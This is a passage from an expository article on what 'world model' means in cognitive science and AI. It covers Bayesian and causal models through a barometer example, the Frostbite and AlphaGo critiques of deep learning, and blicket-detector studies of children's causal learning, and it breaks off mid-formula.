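# Probabilistic causal models as a strong sense of "world model": what minds learn, what neural networks learn, and when the name applies

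## Generative models, causal models and the meanings of "world model"

A world model is an internal representation of an environment that a person, an animal or a machine can use to work things out about that environment without trying them. Psychologists have used the idea since the 1940s, and researchers in artificial intelligence now often use the phrase for very different things. A cognitive scientist may mean a mental model of causes that can explain why a shelf collapsed and what would have held it up. A researcher who studies the insides of neural networks may mean a pattern of numbers that represents where the pieces are on a game board. Researchers disagree about whether such a pattern should have the same name as the mental model.

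In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) reviewed how their colleagues use the term. They found "a very strong meaning for a world model" in the cognitive science tradition that credits people with probabilistic causal models, which represent what causes what and how reliably. They wanted a definition that would cover both systems with such models and much weaker ones, so their criterion requires only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way. The network need not be able to simulate what an action would do.

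In the strong sense, a world model is a learned, structured, probabilistic causal model that lets its owner explain events, predict the effects of intervening on them, judge what would have happened otherwise and pursue new goals. In the weak sense, it is an internal representation from which a simple function can read the state of the world, and it need not simulate or explain anything.

### From Craik to the present confusion

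Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of external reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies into one that closely follows the height of the tide at a given place. On his account, thinking about a bridge works the same way. Without anyone having to send a train across, the mind translates the bridge into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the bridge.

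Craik defined a model as any physical or chemical system with "a similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". The similarity has to hold only in the respects that matter at the moment, and Craik expected every model to break down somewhere. But he required a working model, so a code for the current position on a game board would probably not have satisfied him by itself.

Psychologists applied the idea to causal knowledge. They use the terms mental models and intuitive theories, meaning a person's everyday causal knowledge of a domain, such as how objects move or why people act. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) write from this tradition in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, and their definition of a world model includes an environment's dynamics, rules, objects and underlying causal relations. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You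 Need*, holds that brains are built from the start to construct such models, and contrasts this with systems that first learn predictive patterns in data, with world models left to emerge.

The idea had less steady success in artificial intelligence. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes how SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, used a handmade model of blocks on a table to answer questions about them, and how such models failed to scale to more complex settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, declaring that "the world is its own best model".

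Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, gave the phrase a technical meaning. An agent's action changes the state of the world, and the agent receives observations that show only part of that state. A model-based agent learns what is likely to follow each action and uses that knowledge to plan, while a model-free agent learns directly what to do in each situation. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from around 1990, combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop. Engineers decide in advance which part of such a system is the model, so it is clear whether the system has one.

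Nobody puts a world model into a trained neural network, so researchers have to look for one. They usually use a probe, a simple function that they train to read some property of the world from the network's internal activity. The weak sense of "world model" comes from this research. Li and colleagues compare this research to findings in neuroscience that certain cells in a rat's brain track the animal's location.

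By 2026 the term had gained even more uses. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026), an essay from a company that generates three-dimensional environments, calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today". It sorts the systems by their output. Renderers produce pixels for human eyes, simulators produce the state of a scene in a form that a physics engine can use, and planners produce actions. A video generator may thus count as a world model even if it renders beautiful flames that are physically impossible. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, also criticizes the use of one label for both systems that generate photorealistic video without representing actions and models that agents use to plan.

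These differences in meaning cause practical problems. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how its frames look, while a reinforcement learning researcher may judge it by whether an agent performs better with it, so their reports of progress cannot be compared. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes models that mainly understand the present situation from models that mainly predict the next one, and argues that understanding should come first. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the loosest usage, in which even an action policy, a rule for choosing what to do, can be viewed as implicitly containing a model of the world. Under that usage, it is hard to think of a competent agent that lacks a world model.

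### Generative models and Bayes' rule

A small weather example is enough to define most of the terms. Suppose air pressure is low on a fifth of days and normal on the rest. A storm follows with probability 0.8 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is normal. A barometer points to "low" with probability 0.9 when the pressure is low and 0.1 when it is normal. Given the pressure, the barometer reading and the storm are independent.

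These numbers make up a generative model, which gives a probability distribution over the data by describing how the data could be produced. To simulate a day, one draws the pressure, then draws the needle's position and the weather according to their probabilities given that pressure. On average, 200 of every 1,000 simulated days will have low pressure. The needle will point to "low" on about 180 of those and, by mistake, on about 80 of the other 800.

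Now somebody looks at the barometer and sees a low reading. Bayes' rule gives the way to revise a hypothesis *h* in the light of data *d*:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h | d) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(d | h), the likelihood, is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. For low pressure, the prior is 0.2 and the likelihood of the reading is 0.9. The overall chance of a low reading is 0.26, since 260 of the thousand days have one. The posterior is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The chance of a storm is 0.8 if the pressure is low and 0.1 if it isn't, so after the reading it is 0.69 × 0.8 + 0.31 × 0.1, or about 0.58, up from 0.24 before.

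A discriminative model skips all this and goes straight from the reading to the probability of a storm, 0.58 for a low needle and 0.12 for a normal one. If storm warnings are all that anyone wants, it does the job as well and faster. But *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) points out that it can neither produce new examples nor answer other queries about the data. It can't give the probability of a low reading during a storm, which is 0.63 in the generative model, because it was built only to predict storms from readings.

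A hypothesis can be far larger than "the pressure is low". Ying and colleagues write Bayes' rule with an entire world model as *h*, and they arrange such models in layers. A mental map of New York is at the bottom. General knowledge of physics is higher up and still applies after a move to another city, where it supplies the prior for a new map. They use the term "world-model induction" for forming and revising a model through interaction with an unfamiliar environment.

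A prior is one kind of inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) describe two learners who hear that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and have to guess another. Both guesses fit the evidence, but one learner offers "3,4 -> 5", thinking of the number line, while the other offers "3,4 -> 3", which shares more characters with the original.

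### Seeing, setting and what would have happened

Philosophers often use the barometer as an example because it plainly does not cause the weather. A causal model has to represent that fact, usually with a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here arrows run from air pressure to the barometer's needle and to the storm, but no arrow joins the needle and the storm.

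To intervene on a variable is to set it from outside, overriding its usual causes while leaving the rest of the system to work as before. In the graph, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, this means breaking the arrows that point into the variable. The arithmetic follows the picture. The model as a whole is a product of one factor for each variable:

P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

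If somebody forces the needle down with a finger, the middle factor drops out, because the needle's position no longer depends on the pressure. The other two factors don't change. The chance of a storm is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, the same as before anyone touched the needle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this probability as P(storm | do(needle = low)), to distinguish it from P(storm | needle = low), which is 0.58.

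Setting a barometer's dial by hand tests whether the dial causes storms only if the setting doesn't depend on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* considers an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then sets the dial to match it. The dial still predicts storms but does not cause them. Choosing the setting with a randomising device avoids this problem. Randomised drug trials use the same method. A coin flip decides who takes the drug, so education and health insurance no longer affect who takes it.

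In this case, a learner could not get the difference between seeing and setting from correlations alone, however many days of records it had. Suppose a rival model has the needle driving the pressure and the pressure driving the storm. The needle points to "low" on 26 per cent of days, the pressure is low with probability 0.69 when it does and 0.03 when it does not, and storms depend on pressure as before. Apart from rounding, this model produces every combination of pressure, needle and storm as often as the sensible one, so the two make the same predictions from any observation. Their predictions differ only when somebody forces the needle down, in which case the rival predicts a storm with probability 0.58.

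A model that stores only how often things go together therefore can't answer the question about the finger, because both causal models fit those frequencies. Generating realistic data also doesn't prove that a model has the causes right, since the absurd model generates perfect data. Telling the two causal models apart requires something more, such as knowledge of which events come first, assumptions about the form of the relationships, or an experiment on the barometer.

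Counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened in a given case had something been different, require still more. Suppose the needle pointed to "low" this morning, and we want the chance of a storm had somebody held it at "normal". The encyclopedia's entry on causal models gives a three-step procedure. The first step is to update on what actually happened, which puts the probability of low pressure at 0.69. The second is to make the imagined intervention, which removes the arrow that points into the needle. The third is to recompute, which gives a 0.58 chance of a storm, because holding the needle would have changed nothing about the air.

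| Situation | Chance of a storm |
|---|---|
| Nobody has looked at the barometer | 0.24 |
| Somebody sees the needle at "low" | 0.58 |
| Somebody sees the needle at "normal" | 0.12 |
| Somebody forces the needle to either position | 0.24 |
| The needle read "low", but suppose somebody had held it at "normal" | 0.58 |

Even a correct graph with correct probabilities is not enough to answer some counterfactual questions. Suppose that the pressure was low and a storm came. Would the storm have occurred if the pressure had been normal? Storms occur on 10% of normal-pressure days and 80% of low-pressure days, but these probabilities don't determine why storms occur on normal days. If those storms have causes that would produce them whatever the pressure, then one in eight of the storms on low-pressure days would have come anyway. If low pressure would have prevented them, then none would. So the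 probability that this storm would not have occurred at normal pressure is between 0.875 and 1, even assuming that the causes of storms left off the graph are independent of the pressure. Narrowing this range requires equations that specify how each variable depends on its causes, including those left off the graph, and a probability for each setting of those hidden causes.

### Networks, language models and Marr's levels

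A neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted links. Each unit's activity depends on a weighted sum of the activity it receives, and a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the network produces suitable outputs for its inputs. A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large amount of text, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It is a generative model of text because it gives a probability distribution over text and can produce more of it. Whether it also has a causal model of the things the text describes is a separate question. There is some reason to think it might have something like one. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events behind the words.

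Ku and colleagues use a framework from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedures that reach or approximate that solution, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry them out. Marr used a cash register as an example. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their goods are rung up in, and the rules of addition capture that expectation regardless of how the machine stores its digits or whether it runs on gears or chips.

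Describing the problem a system was trained to solve can be enough to predict some of its behaviour. A system trained to predict text should be more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant. Ku and colleagues report this pattern in tests of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent when it was 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often.

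Bayesian models of the mind are claims about the computational level, but they are easily misread as claims about the procedure a mind uses. A person who sees the low needle and puts the chance of a storm a little above one half might be applying Bayes' rule, imagining a handful of possible days and counting the stormy ones, or just remembering what followed past low readings. Forcing the needle down would help to separate these procedures, since someone relying only on memories would have no reason to change the estimate. Griffiths and colleagues use Marr's distinction to accommodate both sides of the dispute. They propose that symbolic models describe the problems minds solve, while neural networks describe how minds and brains approximate the solutions. If they are right, a causal graph could correctly describe what someone knows about barometers even if nothing in that person's head resembles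 a graph.

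## The strong view: what a mind's model must be able to do

A two-year-old can start using the word "horse" properly after seeing only a few horses, although those examples also fit endless other meanings, such as "animal" or "any horse except a Clydesdale". In *How to Grow a Mind*, Tenenbaum, Kemp and colleagues (2011) treat this as a small case of the general puzzle of how people learn so much from so little. The examples alone can't rule out the other meanings, so the child must already have some knowledge that helps her interpret them. On their account, this knowledge is a probabilistic generative model. It represents the causal processes behind what the child observes, including hidden variables she can only infer.

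In 2016 Lake and colleagues used this theory of the mind to criticize artificial intelligence and propose improvements. They contrast two approaches to intelligence. In the first, learning means finding patterns in data, often by building layers of features until a system can classify its inputs. In the second, learning means building a model of the world, and thinking means using that model to explain observations, imagine what could have happened instead, and plan.

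Both approaches produce predictions, so it isn't obvious what explanation adds. One of their examples is a network that learns to predict the paths of several balls bouncing in a box. Its predictions might rest on something like Newton's laws, or on regularities that hold only in that box. Accurate predictions in familiar cases don't show which, but one can test the network by changing the number and shape of the balls, or by tilting the box. A network that had learned some mechanics should still predict the paths well, because the laws of motion don't depend on the box.

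A sceptic could argue, with some justification, that the tilted box is just another prediction test and that "explanation" just means prediction over a wider range of cases. But that range includes cases that never occurred, such as where the balls would have gone had the box been round, and no record of past observations contains those.

The distinction between model building and pattern recognition differs from the one between symbolic programs and neural networks. Lake and colleagues place some neural-network research from the 1980s closer to model building, and treat the large image classifiers of the 2010s as purer examples of pattern recognition.

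### The Frostbite challenge

Their main example is Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player controls Frostbite Bailey, who has to build an igloo before time runs out by jumping between ice floes that drift left and right. Landing on a white floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. Fish are worth extra points, while the water, geese, crabs, clams and bears are dangerous. Once the igloo is complete, Bailey has to reach it safely.

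In 2015 DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 Atari games from only the screen pixels and the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of them, but not on Frostbite. The professional player used for comparison practised each game for about two hours. The DQN played Frostbite for about 924 hours and revisited each frame about eight more times on average during training, but it scored less than a tenth as much as the professional.

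Later networks have beaten that score. By 2016 one improved version had reached 83 per cent of the professional's score and another 96 per cent, or 172 per cent by a less robust measure. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games of the usual Atari benchmark, including Frostbite. But Lake and colleagues relied more on how slowly the networks learned than on their final scores. After two hours, the version that eventually reached 83 per cent was below 3.5 per cent, hardly better than pressing buttons at random, which earns about 1.5 per cent. It was at 19 per cent after 116 hours and 46 per cent after 231.

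People pick up the basics in minutes. Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then tried the game themselves. The professional had averaged 4,335 points over thirty games. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after fifteen, and Tenenbaum scored 6,710 within twenty. Their scores came from single, informal games, and both had a stake in the result, but the gap between minutes and hundreds of hours is too large for that to matter much.

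A more serious complaint is that the comparison was unfair, because Ullman and Tenenbaum had decades of experience with objects, animals and other games, while the DQN began with almost none. Lake and colleagues agree, and say that this difference in prior knowledge is their point. Even a young child new to Frostbite will guess that birds and fish are things to touch or avoid, and anyone will suspect that the bear is dangerous. Lake and colleagues are not much concerned with whether that knowledge came from evolution or experience.

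They also considered whether a network could acquire the same head start from enough data, tasks and computing power. They sympathised with this hope but doubted it, because evolution could alter the structure of brains over millions of years, whereas the usual training methods only adjust the weights within a structure that researchers have chosen. They wrote this before large language models, but Tenenbaum was still sceptical in 2026. He points to mice, which learn to move about and handle objects with brains about a thousandth the size of ours, no language and no huge body of training data. Mice are evidence that a learner can model the physical world without text, but not that a machine couldn't learn to do so from text, and they have their own long evolutionary history to draw on.

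Lake and colleagues put as much weight on what players can do with the game once they know it. They suggest imagining Frostbite with a different aim:

- get the lowest score you can
- get as close as possible to 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 points without going over
- beat the friend playing next to you, but only just, to spare their feelings
- stay alive as long as you can
- die as quickly as you can
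- finish each level at the last moment before the cold kills you
- reach the furthest level you haven't seen, whatever your score
- look for hidden surprises left by the programmers
- collect as many fish as possible
- touch every floe on the screen exactly once
- teach a friend to play as efficiently as possible

A person could try any of these immediately. The DQN would need retraining, and Lake and colleagues expected that even changing the colour of the objects would ruin its play. Their claim about people was a conjecture, and they gave no measurements for either people or the network. But the way a DQN works gives good reason to believe their claim about the network.

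### Six criteria

The 2016 article by Lake and colleagues, the 2025 paper by Ying and colleagues, and *How to Grow a Mind* together set out six requirements for a mind's model. None of the six is a test of whether the phrase "world model" applies. Lake and colleagues were listing ingredients of human-like learning, and they expected the list to grow. A system could therefore lack one of the six and still have a lesser kind of model.

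According to Tenenbaum and colleagues, the model should be generative and probabilistic. Suppose John coughs, and he might have a cold, lung disease or heartburn. Only the cold seems a good explanation, because it is common and makes people cough. Lung disease also makes people cough but is uncommon, and heartburn is common but doesn't make people cough. Bayes' rule combines these facts by multiplying how probable each condition is by how probable a cough would be if John had it. A system with strict rules and no probabilities could discard explanations that contradict the evidence, but a cough is consistent with both a cold and lung disease, so the system would have no basis for choosing between them. A discriminative model, like the one for storm warnings, might diagnose John correctly, but it could not predict the other effects of a cold.

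It is less clear that a model must always generate its data. Anyone can tell that the water in a sealed bottle will still be inside after the bottle rolls down the stairs. They don't need to simulate the fall, because a simple constraint (sealed bottles don't leak) gives the answer.

In all three texts, the model must be causal, though they describe causality slightly differently. Lake and colleagues describe it as knowledge of how processes in the world produce what we perceive. Tenenbaum and colleagues describe it as a directed relationship that supports intervention from outside, which is easier to test. The backwards model of the barometer, in which the needle drives the air pressure, fails only the intervention test. A system without causal knowledge could not work out the effect of an action that nobody had tried.

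It would also be poor at identifying which facts about a thing matter. Wood and money both burn, but people connect "flammable" more closely with wood because of the role each plays in the world. Lake and colleagues saw a similar weakness in a 2015 captioning network, which often named the main objects in a photograph correctly but missed the forces at work or what the people were thinking.

Lake and colleagues also want the model to be compositional, made of parts that its owner can recombine, and Ying and colleagues include objects in their definition of a world model. A player who sees each bird in Frostbite as an instance of the same kind has to learn only once that birds are dangerous, and can then handle a later level with more of them. A system that treated every screen as one whole pattern would have to learn each arrangement separately. Lake and colleagues grant that neural networks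 have some of this ability, since those that recognise objects develop detectors for parts, which new objects can activate in new combinations.

Tenenbaum and colleagues add that the right structure depends on the question. A family tree of species helps in judging whether horses have a muscle protein found in cows and rhinos, because close relatives tend to share such traits. A network of which species infects which is more useful for the spread of a disease, and a two-dimensional map is better than either for the geography of cities. A learner with only one kind of structure would generalise badly in some of these domains.

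The requirement that a model serve new goals without retraining comes mainly from Lake and colleagues, and the mathematics of the DQN shows what they had in mind. The network estimates a value Q for each action *a* in each state *s* of the game. Leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the ideal values satisfy

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the states *s′* that might come next. P is the chance of each, R is the reward for getting there, and the last term is the value of the best action available from then on. A model-based player stores P and R separately. When the aim changes to catching fish, she replaces R and works out new values using the same P.

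The DQN stores only its estimates of the finished values. A low value may mean that a move kills Bailey or only that it earns few points, so the values alone don't show how to die quickly. Always choosing the lowest-valued move wouldn't reliably produce the lowest score either, because each value is estimated on the assumption that later moves will aim for the highest score.

Some goals on the list need more than a new R. To teach a friend, for example, a player also needs some idea of what the friend knows. People's flexibility has limits too, since practised skills become habits. Lake and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a shift from model-based to model-free control.

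Even a program that plans ahead can fail this test. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined neural networks with a search through future positions. Lake and colleagues asked how it would manage on a board shaped like a doughnut or the English city of Milton Keynes, or in a version where the winner is the player who goes longer without capturing a stone. A skilled human could adapt, but people would have had to reprogram and retrain AlphaGo for many of these variants, because it had learned to judge positions only in the ordinary game.

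All three texts also expect a mind to learn its model from little data. Lee Sedol had probably played about 50,000 games of Go in his life when he met AlphaGo, which had learned from 100 million or more. Tenenbaum and colleagues explain how a child could learn the word "horse" from hearing it used for three different horses. If the word meant "animal", it would be a suspicious coincidence that all three examples were horses. "Any horse except a Clydesdale" fits the examples as closely as "horse" does, but it would be a peculiar meaning for a word, so it has a low prior probability. Without such priors, the child would need evidence against every odd alternative.

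Unlike the others, this condition concerns how a system gets its model. Two players might reach the same good model of Frostbite, one after twenty minutes and the other after 900 hours. Someone who only wants to know what a finished network contains could reasonably drop the condition. But for a robot in an unfamiliar building, it may matter more than any of the others.

Ying and colleagues care most about this kind of situation. In their sense, a world model covers how an environment works as well as what is in it, and they value it because an agent can use it to simulate different states of the world. They call the process of forming and revising such a model world-model induction, and they think it never finishes because old knowledge can go out of date. They complain that much AI research examines only static representations that a network has learned from a large, ready-made dataset.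 A researcher might test whether the network can predict the next frame of a video, or whether a map can be recovered from its activity. They find such results valuable but insufficient, because a network could pass both tests and still fail in a new environment.

Their last requirement is that the model have levels and stay open to revision. They write the posterior for a whole world model Ω, given new observations *e*, as

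P(Ω | e) ∝ P(e | Ω₁) × P(Ω₁ | Ω₂) × … × P(Ωₙ | Ωₙ₊₁)

Ω₁ is the "instance" model of one environment, such as the first level of Super Mario. The higher terms are more abstract models, such as a model of how platform games work. Only Ω₁ predicts the observations directly, and the higher models supply priors. Knowing what a mushroom does in the first level helps with the second level, and knowing how platform games work helps with a different game. A system without the higher models would have to learn each new environment from scratch.

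A system that couldn't revise its model would keep relying on it after the world had changed. People revise theirs readily. A newcomer to Frostbite may think the fish are harmful, then learn that they earn points, and later that Bailey can reverse a floe's direction by giving up one piece of the igloo. People can even learn to navigate artificial environments that break basic laws of physics, which suggests that a prior at the upper levels guides their learning but doesn't strictly limit it.

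### How literally to take the model

Lake and colleagues don't require a causal model in the mind to copy the real mechanism. They regard one theory of speech perception, in which listeners work out the movements of the speaker's vocal tract, as more literal than a causal model needs to be. Their program for learning handwritten characters represents a letter as an abstract procedure for drawing it, without modeling the muscles. A mental model of physics can likewise be approximate, incomplete and oversimplified.

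"Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People" also allows that a neural network could do some or all of the job. In a machine that plays Frostbite, a network might make quick guesses about the objects on the screen for a structured model to check. Or, with the right ingredients, the network might itself be the causal model.

Tenenbaum and colleagues had been less accommodating in 2011. They wrote that neural-network theories of the mind deny that brains encode rich structured knowledge, and cited a strong consensus that symbols and structures are essential for thought. They admitted that how neural circuits could represent such symbols was unsolved. The later concession affects the argument about machines. If a network can be the causal model, failing to find anything like a symbol in its weights doesn't settle whether it has a world model in the strong sense. Researchers have to test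 whether it can predict the effects of interventions, recombine what it knows and take on new goals.

People also don't need a single model of everything. Tenenbaum proposed in 2026 that people build small models as needed from remembered pieces of earlier ones, and include only the variables relevant to the question. Between uses, the knowledge may be spread implicitly through long-term memory, much as a language model's knowledge is spread through its weights. If he is right, researchers would not find a complete causal model in anyone's brain, even if the strong view is true.

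The free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, has weaker requirements. Li and colleagues nevertheless cite a 2021 paper by Friston, with Tenenbaum among his co-authors, alongside the other work on probabilistic causal models. In this theory a brain has a generative model *p* of its observations *o* and of the hidden states *s* behind them. It also keeps a running estimate *q* of those hidden states, and it works to reduce a quantity called free energy:

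F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − log p(o)

The first term measures how far the estimate is from the posterior Bayes' rule would give. The second grows as the observations become less probable under the model. An organism can reduce F by improving its estimate or its model, or by acting to bring about observations it expects.

The formula doesn't depend on what the generative model is made of, which could be a program full of objects and relations or a mass of numbers in a neural network. The 2021 paper treats symbols as something that may emerge in such a system and describes probabilistic programs as very promising, but the principle requires neither. A system could therefore satisfy the principle with a generative model that lacks reusable parts, or even one that has the causes the wrong way round. As long as nobody touches the needle, the backwards model of the barometer gives every observation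 the same probability as the correct model does, and so has the same free energy.

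## Learning causes from a few observations

Someone who flips an unfamiliar switch and sees a lamp come on will usually conclude that the switch controls the lamp. One event is too little evidence for a statistical test, so the conclusion must also rest on something the person already knew. Psychologists who hold the strong view have studied how young children reach such conclusions, often using a toy box.

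### The blicket detector

The box, known as the blicket detector, lights up and plays music when certain blocks are on top of it. An experimenter tells the child that "blickets make the machine go". Blickets look just like other blocks, so the child can identify them only by what the box does. (A hidden assistant actually controls the box, but neither children nor adults guess this.)

*A theory of causal learning in children* (Gopnik, Glymour and colleagues, 2004) describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds saw block A light a box, block B fail to light it, and the two together light it twice. The children called A a blicket, meaning a block that lights the box, 96 per cent of the time and B 41 per cent of the time. In a second task, the box again lit up on two of B's three tries, but B was alone on it each time, and the children called B a blicket 81.5 per cent of the time.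 So they weren't simply counting how often the box lit up with B on it. Even 30-month-olds, who had to choose one of the two blocks, picked A 78 per cent of the time in the first task and showed no real preference in the second.

The children might still have been associating the word "blicket" with the lights without thinking about causes. To test this, the experimenters put B on the box, where it did nothing, then replaced it with A, which lit the box. They put B back beside A while the box was still on and asked, "Can you make it stop?" The children had never seen anyone stop the box by taking a block away. They removed only A three quarters of the time. When each block had lit the box on its own, they most often removed both together.

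Another experiment resembles the barometer problem, in which two causal models fit every observation and only an intervention can tell them apart. Sixteen four-year-olds watched two puppets that always moved together, and knew that one "special" puppet was making the other move. Then the experimenter moved one puppet by hand while the other stayed still. In 78 per cent of their answers, the children said the still puppet was the special one. They were right, because moving the special puppet would have made the other move too. When the experimenter put a rock in front of the puppet instead of moving it, the children gave this answer only 31 per cent of the time.

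### Backwards blocking

In another experiment that Gopnik and colleagues describe, A and B lit the box together twice, and then A went on the box alone. If A failed to light it, three- and four-year-olds always said that B was a blicket. If A lit it, they called B a blicket only 31 per cent of the time, although B had done the same things in both cases. When asked to make the box go, they put B on alone 84 per cent of the time in the first case and 19 per cent in the second. Psychologists call the result in the second case backwards blocking, because later evidence that A lights the box makes children less likely to think that B does.

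It is a problem for the best-known theory of associative learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule. In that theory, each block has a strength of association with the lights, and after each trial the strengths of the blocks that were on the box change by

change in strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of the blocks present)

B was off the box when A was tested alone, so under the original rule B's strength couldn't change and should be the same whether or not A activated the box. Later versions of the rule let the strength of an absent block fall, which can produce backwards blocking.

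In *Theory-Based Causal Inference*, Tenenbaum and Griffiths explained the result with Bayes' rule. Suppose each of the two blocks independently has a prior probability of 1/3 of being a cause, and the box lights if and only if at least one cause is on it. Under each of the four possible combinations of causes, any observation is either impossible or certain, so a learner only has to cross out the combinations that conflict with the observations and rescale the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1.

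| Which blocks are causes | At first | After A and B light the box | If A alone then lights it | If A alone then fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 2/9 | 2/5 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Only B | 2/9 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Chance that B is a cause** | **1/3** | **3/5** | **1/3** | **1** |

The probability that B is a cause rises from 1/3 to 0.6 when A and B light the box together, because at least one of them must be a cause. It falls back to 1/3 once A lights the box alone. A would have lit the box whatever was beside it, so the earlier trials give no information about B. If A instead fails to light the box alone, B must be the cause.

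A prior of 1/3 comes close to the children's 31 per cent, but about half the blocks in the warm-up had worked, which suggests a prior nearer 1/2, and critics complain that Bayesians choose priors to fit the answers. A better test is to set the prior in advance. With a prior of 1/6, the probability that B is a cause rises from 0.17 to 0.55 and then returns to 0.17. With a prior of 5/6, the probability rises from 0.83 to 0.86 and then returns to 0.83.

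In *Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility*, Sobel (2011) reports such a test, which he ran with Tenenbaum and Gopnik. Children first saw twelve identical blocks go on the box, and either two or ten of them lit it. Then two new blocks, A and B, lit it together, and A lit it alone. Four-year-olds said that B was a blicket about 20 per cent of the time when blickets were rare and about 80 per cent when they were common.

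These figures are very close to 1/6 and 5/6, but they are percentages of answers, not measurements of how confident the children were. A child who gave B a 17 per cent chance and always chose the likelier answer would never say yes. The percentages match the children's confidence only if children say yes with about the probability they give to that answer being right. The direction of the difference is better evidence than the exact numbers. Associative theories, even those that handle backwards blocking, have trouble explaining the difference because A and B did the same things in both groups.

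Three-year-olds said yes about 80 per cent of the time whether blickets were rare or common. Sobel suspected they didn't know that something stable about a block makes the box light. Without that assumption, A might have failed to work when the two blocks were together, so B may have lit the box. Because children of that age already understand a good deal about desires, he and Sarah Munro stuck cardboard eyes on the box, named it Mr. Blicket, and told three-year-olds that it lit up for things it liked. When Mr. Blicket liked most things, 93 per cent said that he liked B, compared with 44 per cent when he liked few. With an ordinary machine and rare blickets, the figure was 72 per cent. The younger children could apparently use the base rate once the situation made sense to them, though 44 per cent is still well above 1/6.

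Adults can make finer judgements. In *Bayes and blickets*, Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues told sixty students that a scanner could detect "super lead" in pencils, and showed different groups base rates of super lead from 1/6 to 5/6. The students rated how likely each of two new pencils was to contain super lead before the test, after the scanner detected it in the pair, and after the scanner detected it in one pencil alone. Their average ratings correlated at 0.97 with the Bayesian probabilities.

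Much of this has a simpler explanation. People could deduce that A is a cause, notice that they know nothing about B, and fall back on the base rate. Tenenbaum and Griffiths tested this with three objects and a low base rate. A and B set off the detector together, and then A and C did. Deduction alone can't determine which of them are causes. With a prior of 1/6, Bayes' rule gives A a probability of 0.88 and B and C 0.27 each, because a single cause present both times is more likely than two separate ones. People likewise became fairly sure of A but not certain, and rated B and C above the base rate but below one half.

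Children seem to have more trouble as the number of objects grows. In *Don't throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater* (2024), Benton, Kamper and colleagues showed five- and six-year-olds three objects that set off a detector together, then gave them evidence about one or two of the objects separately. The children revised their earlier judgements in the easier version but not in the harder one, and a simple associative model fitted their answers better than a Bayesian one. Each extra object doubles the number of possibilities a Bayesian learner must consider, from four with two objects to sixteen with four, while an associative learner has only one more associative strength to track. Benton and colleagues suspect that children can learn in both ways and use the simpler one when the task is demanding. They also note that with a stricter comparison, in which an unrelated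 object set off the detector in place of A, five-year-olds showed backwards blocking but four-year-olds did not.

The strong view is compatible with this if Bayes' rule describes the problem and children only approximate the solution. But the approximation appears to fail quite early, and the clearest results with children come from tasks with only two blocks.

### Whether a cause exists and how strong it is

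Many theories of causal judgement concern the strength of a cause. The simplest measure, ΔP, is the probability of the effect when the cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. In *Theory-Based Causal Induction*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2009) build on their 2005 work to separate the question of how strong a causal link is from the question of whether the link exists at all.

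Suppose a mouse that gets an injection expresses a certain gene, and a mouse that gets none does not. ΔP is 1. It is still 1 if the same thing happens with eight mice in each group, although that is much better evidence that the injection works.

Their method compares two graphs. In the first, only background causes can switch the gene on, with some unknown probability w₀. In the second, the injection has its own independent probability w₁ of doing so, which gives

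P(gene on | injection) = 1 − (1 − w₀) × (1 − w₁)

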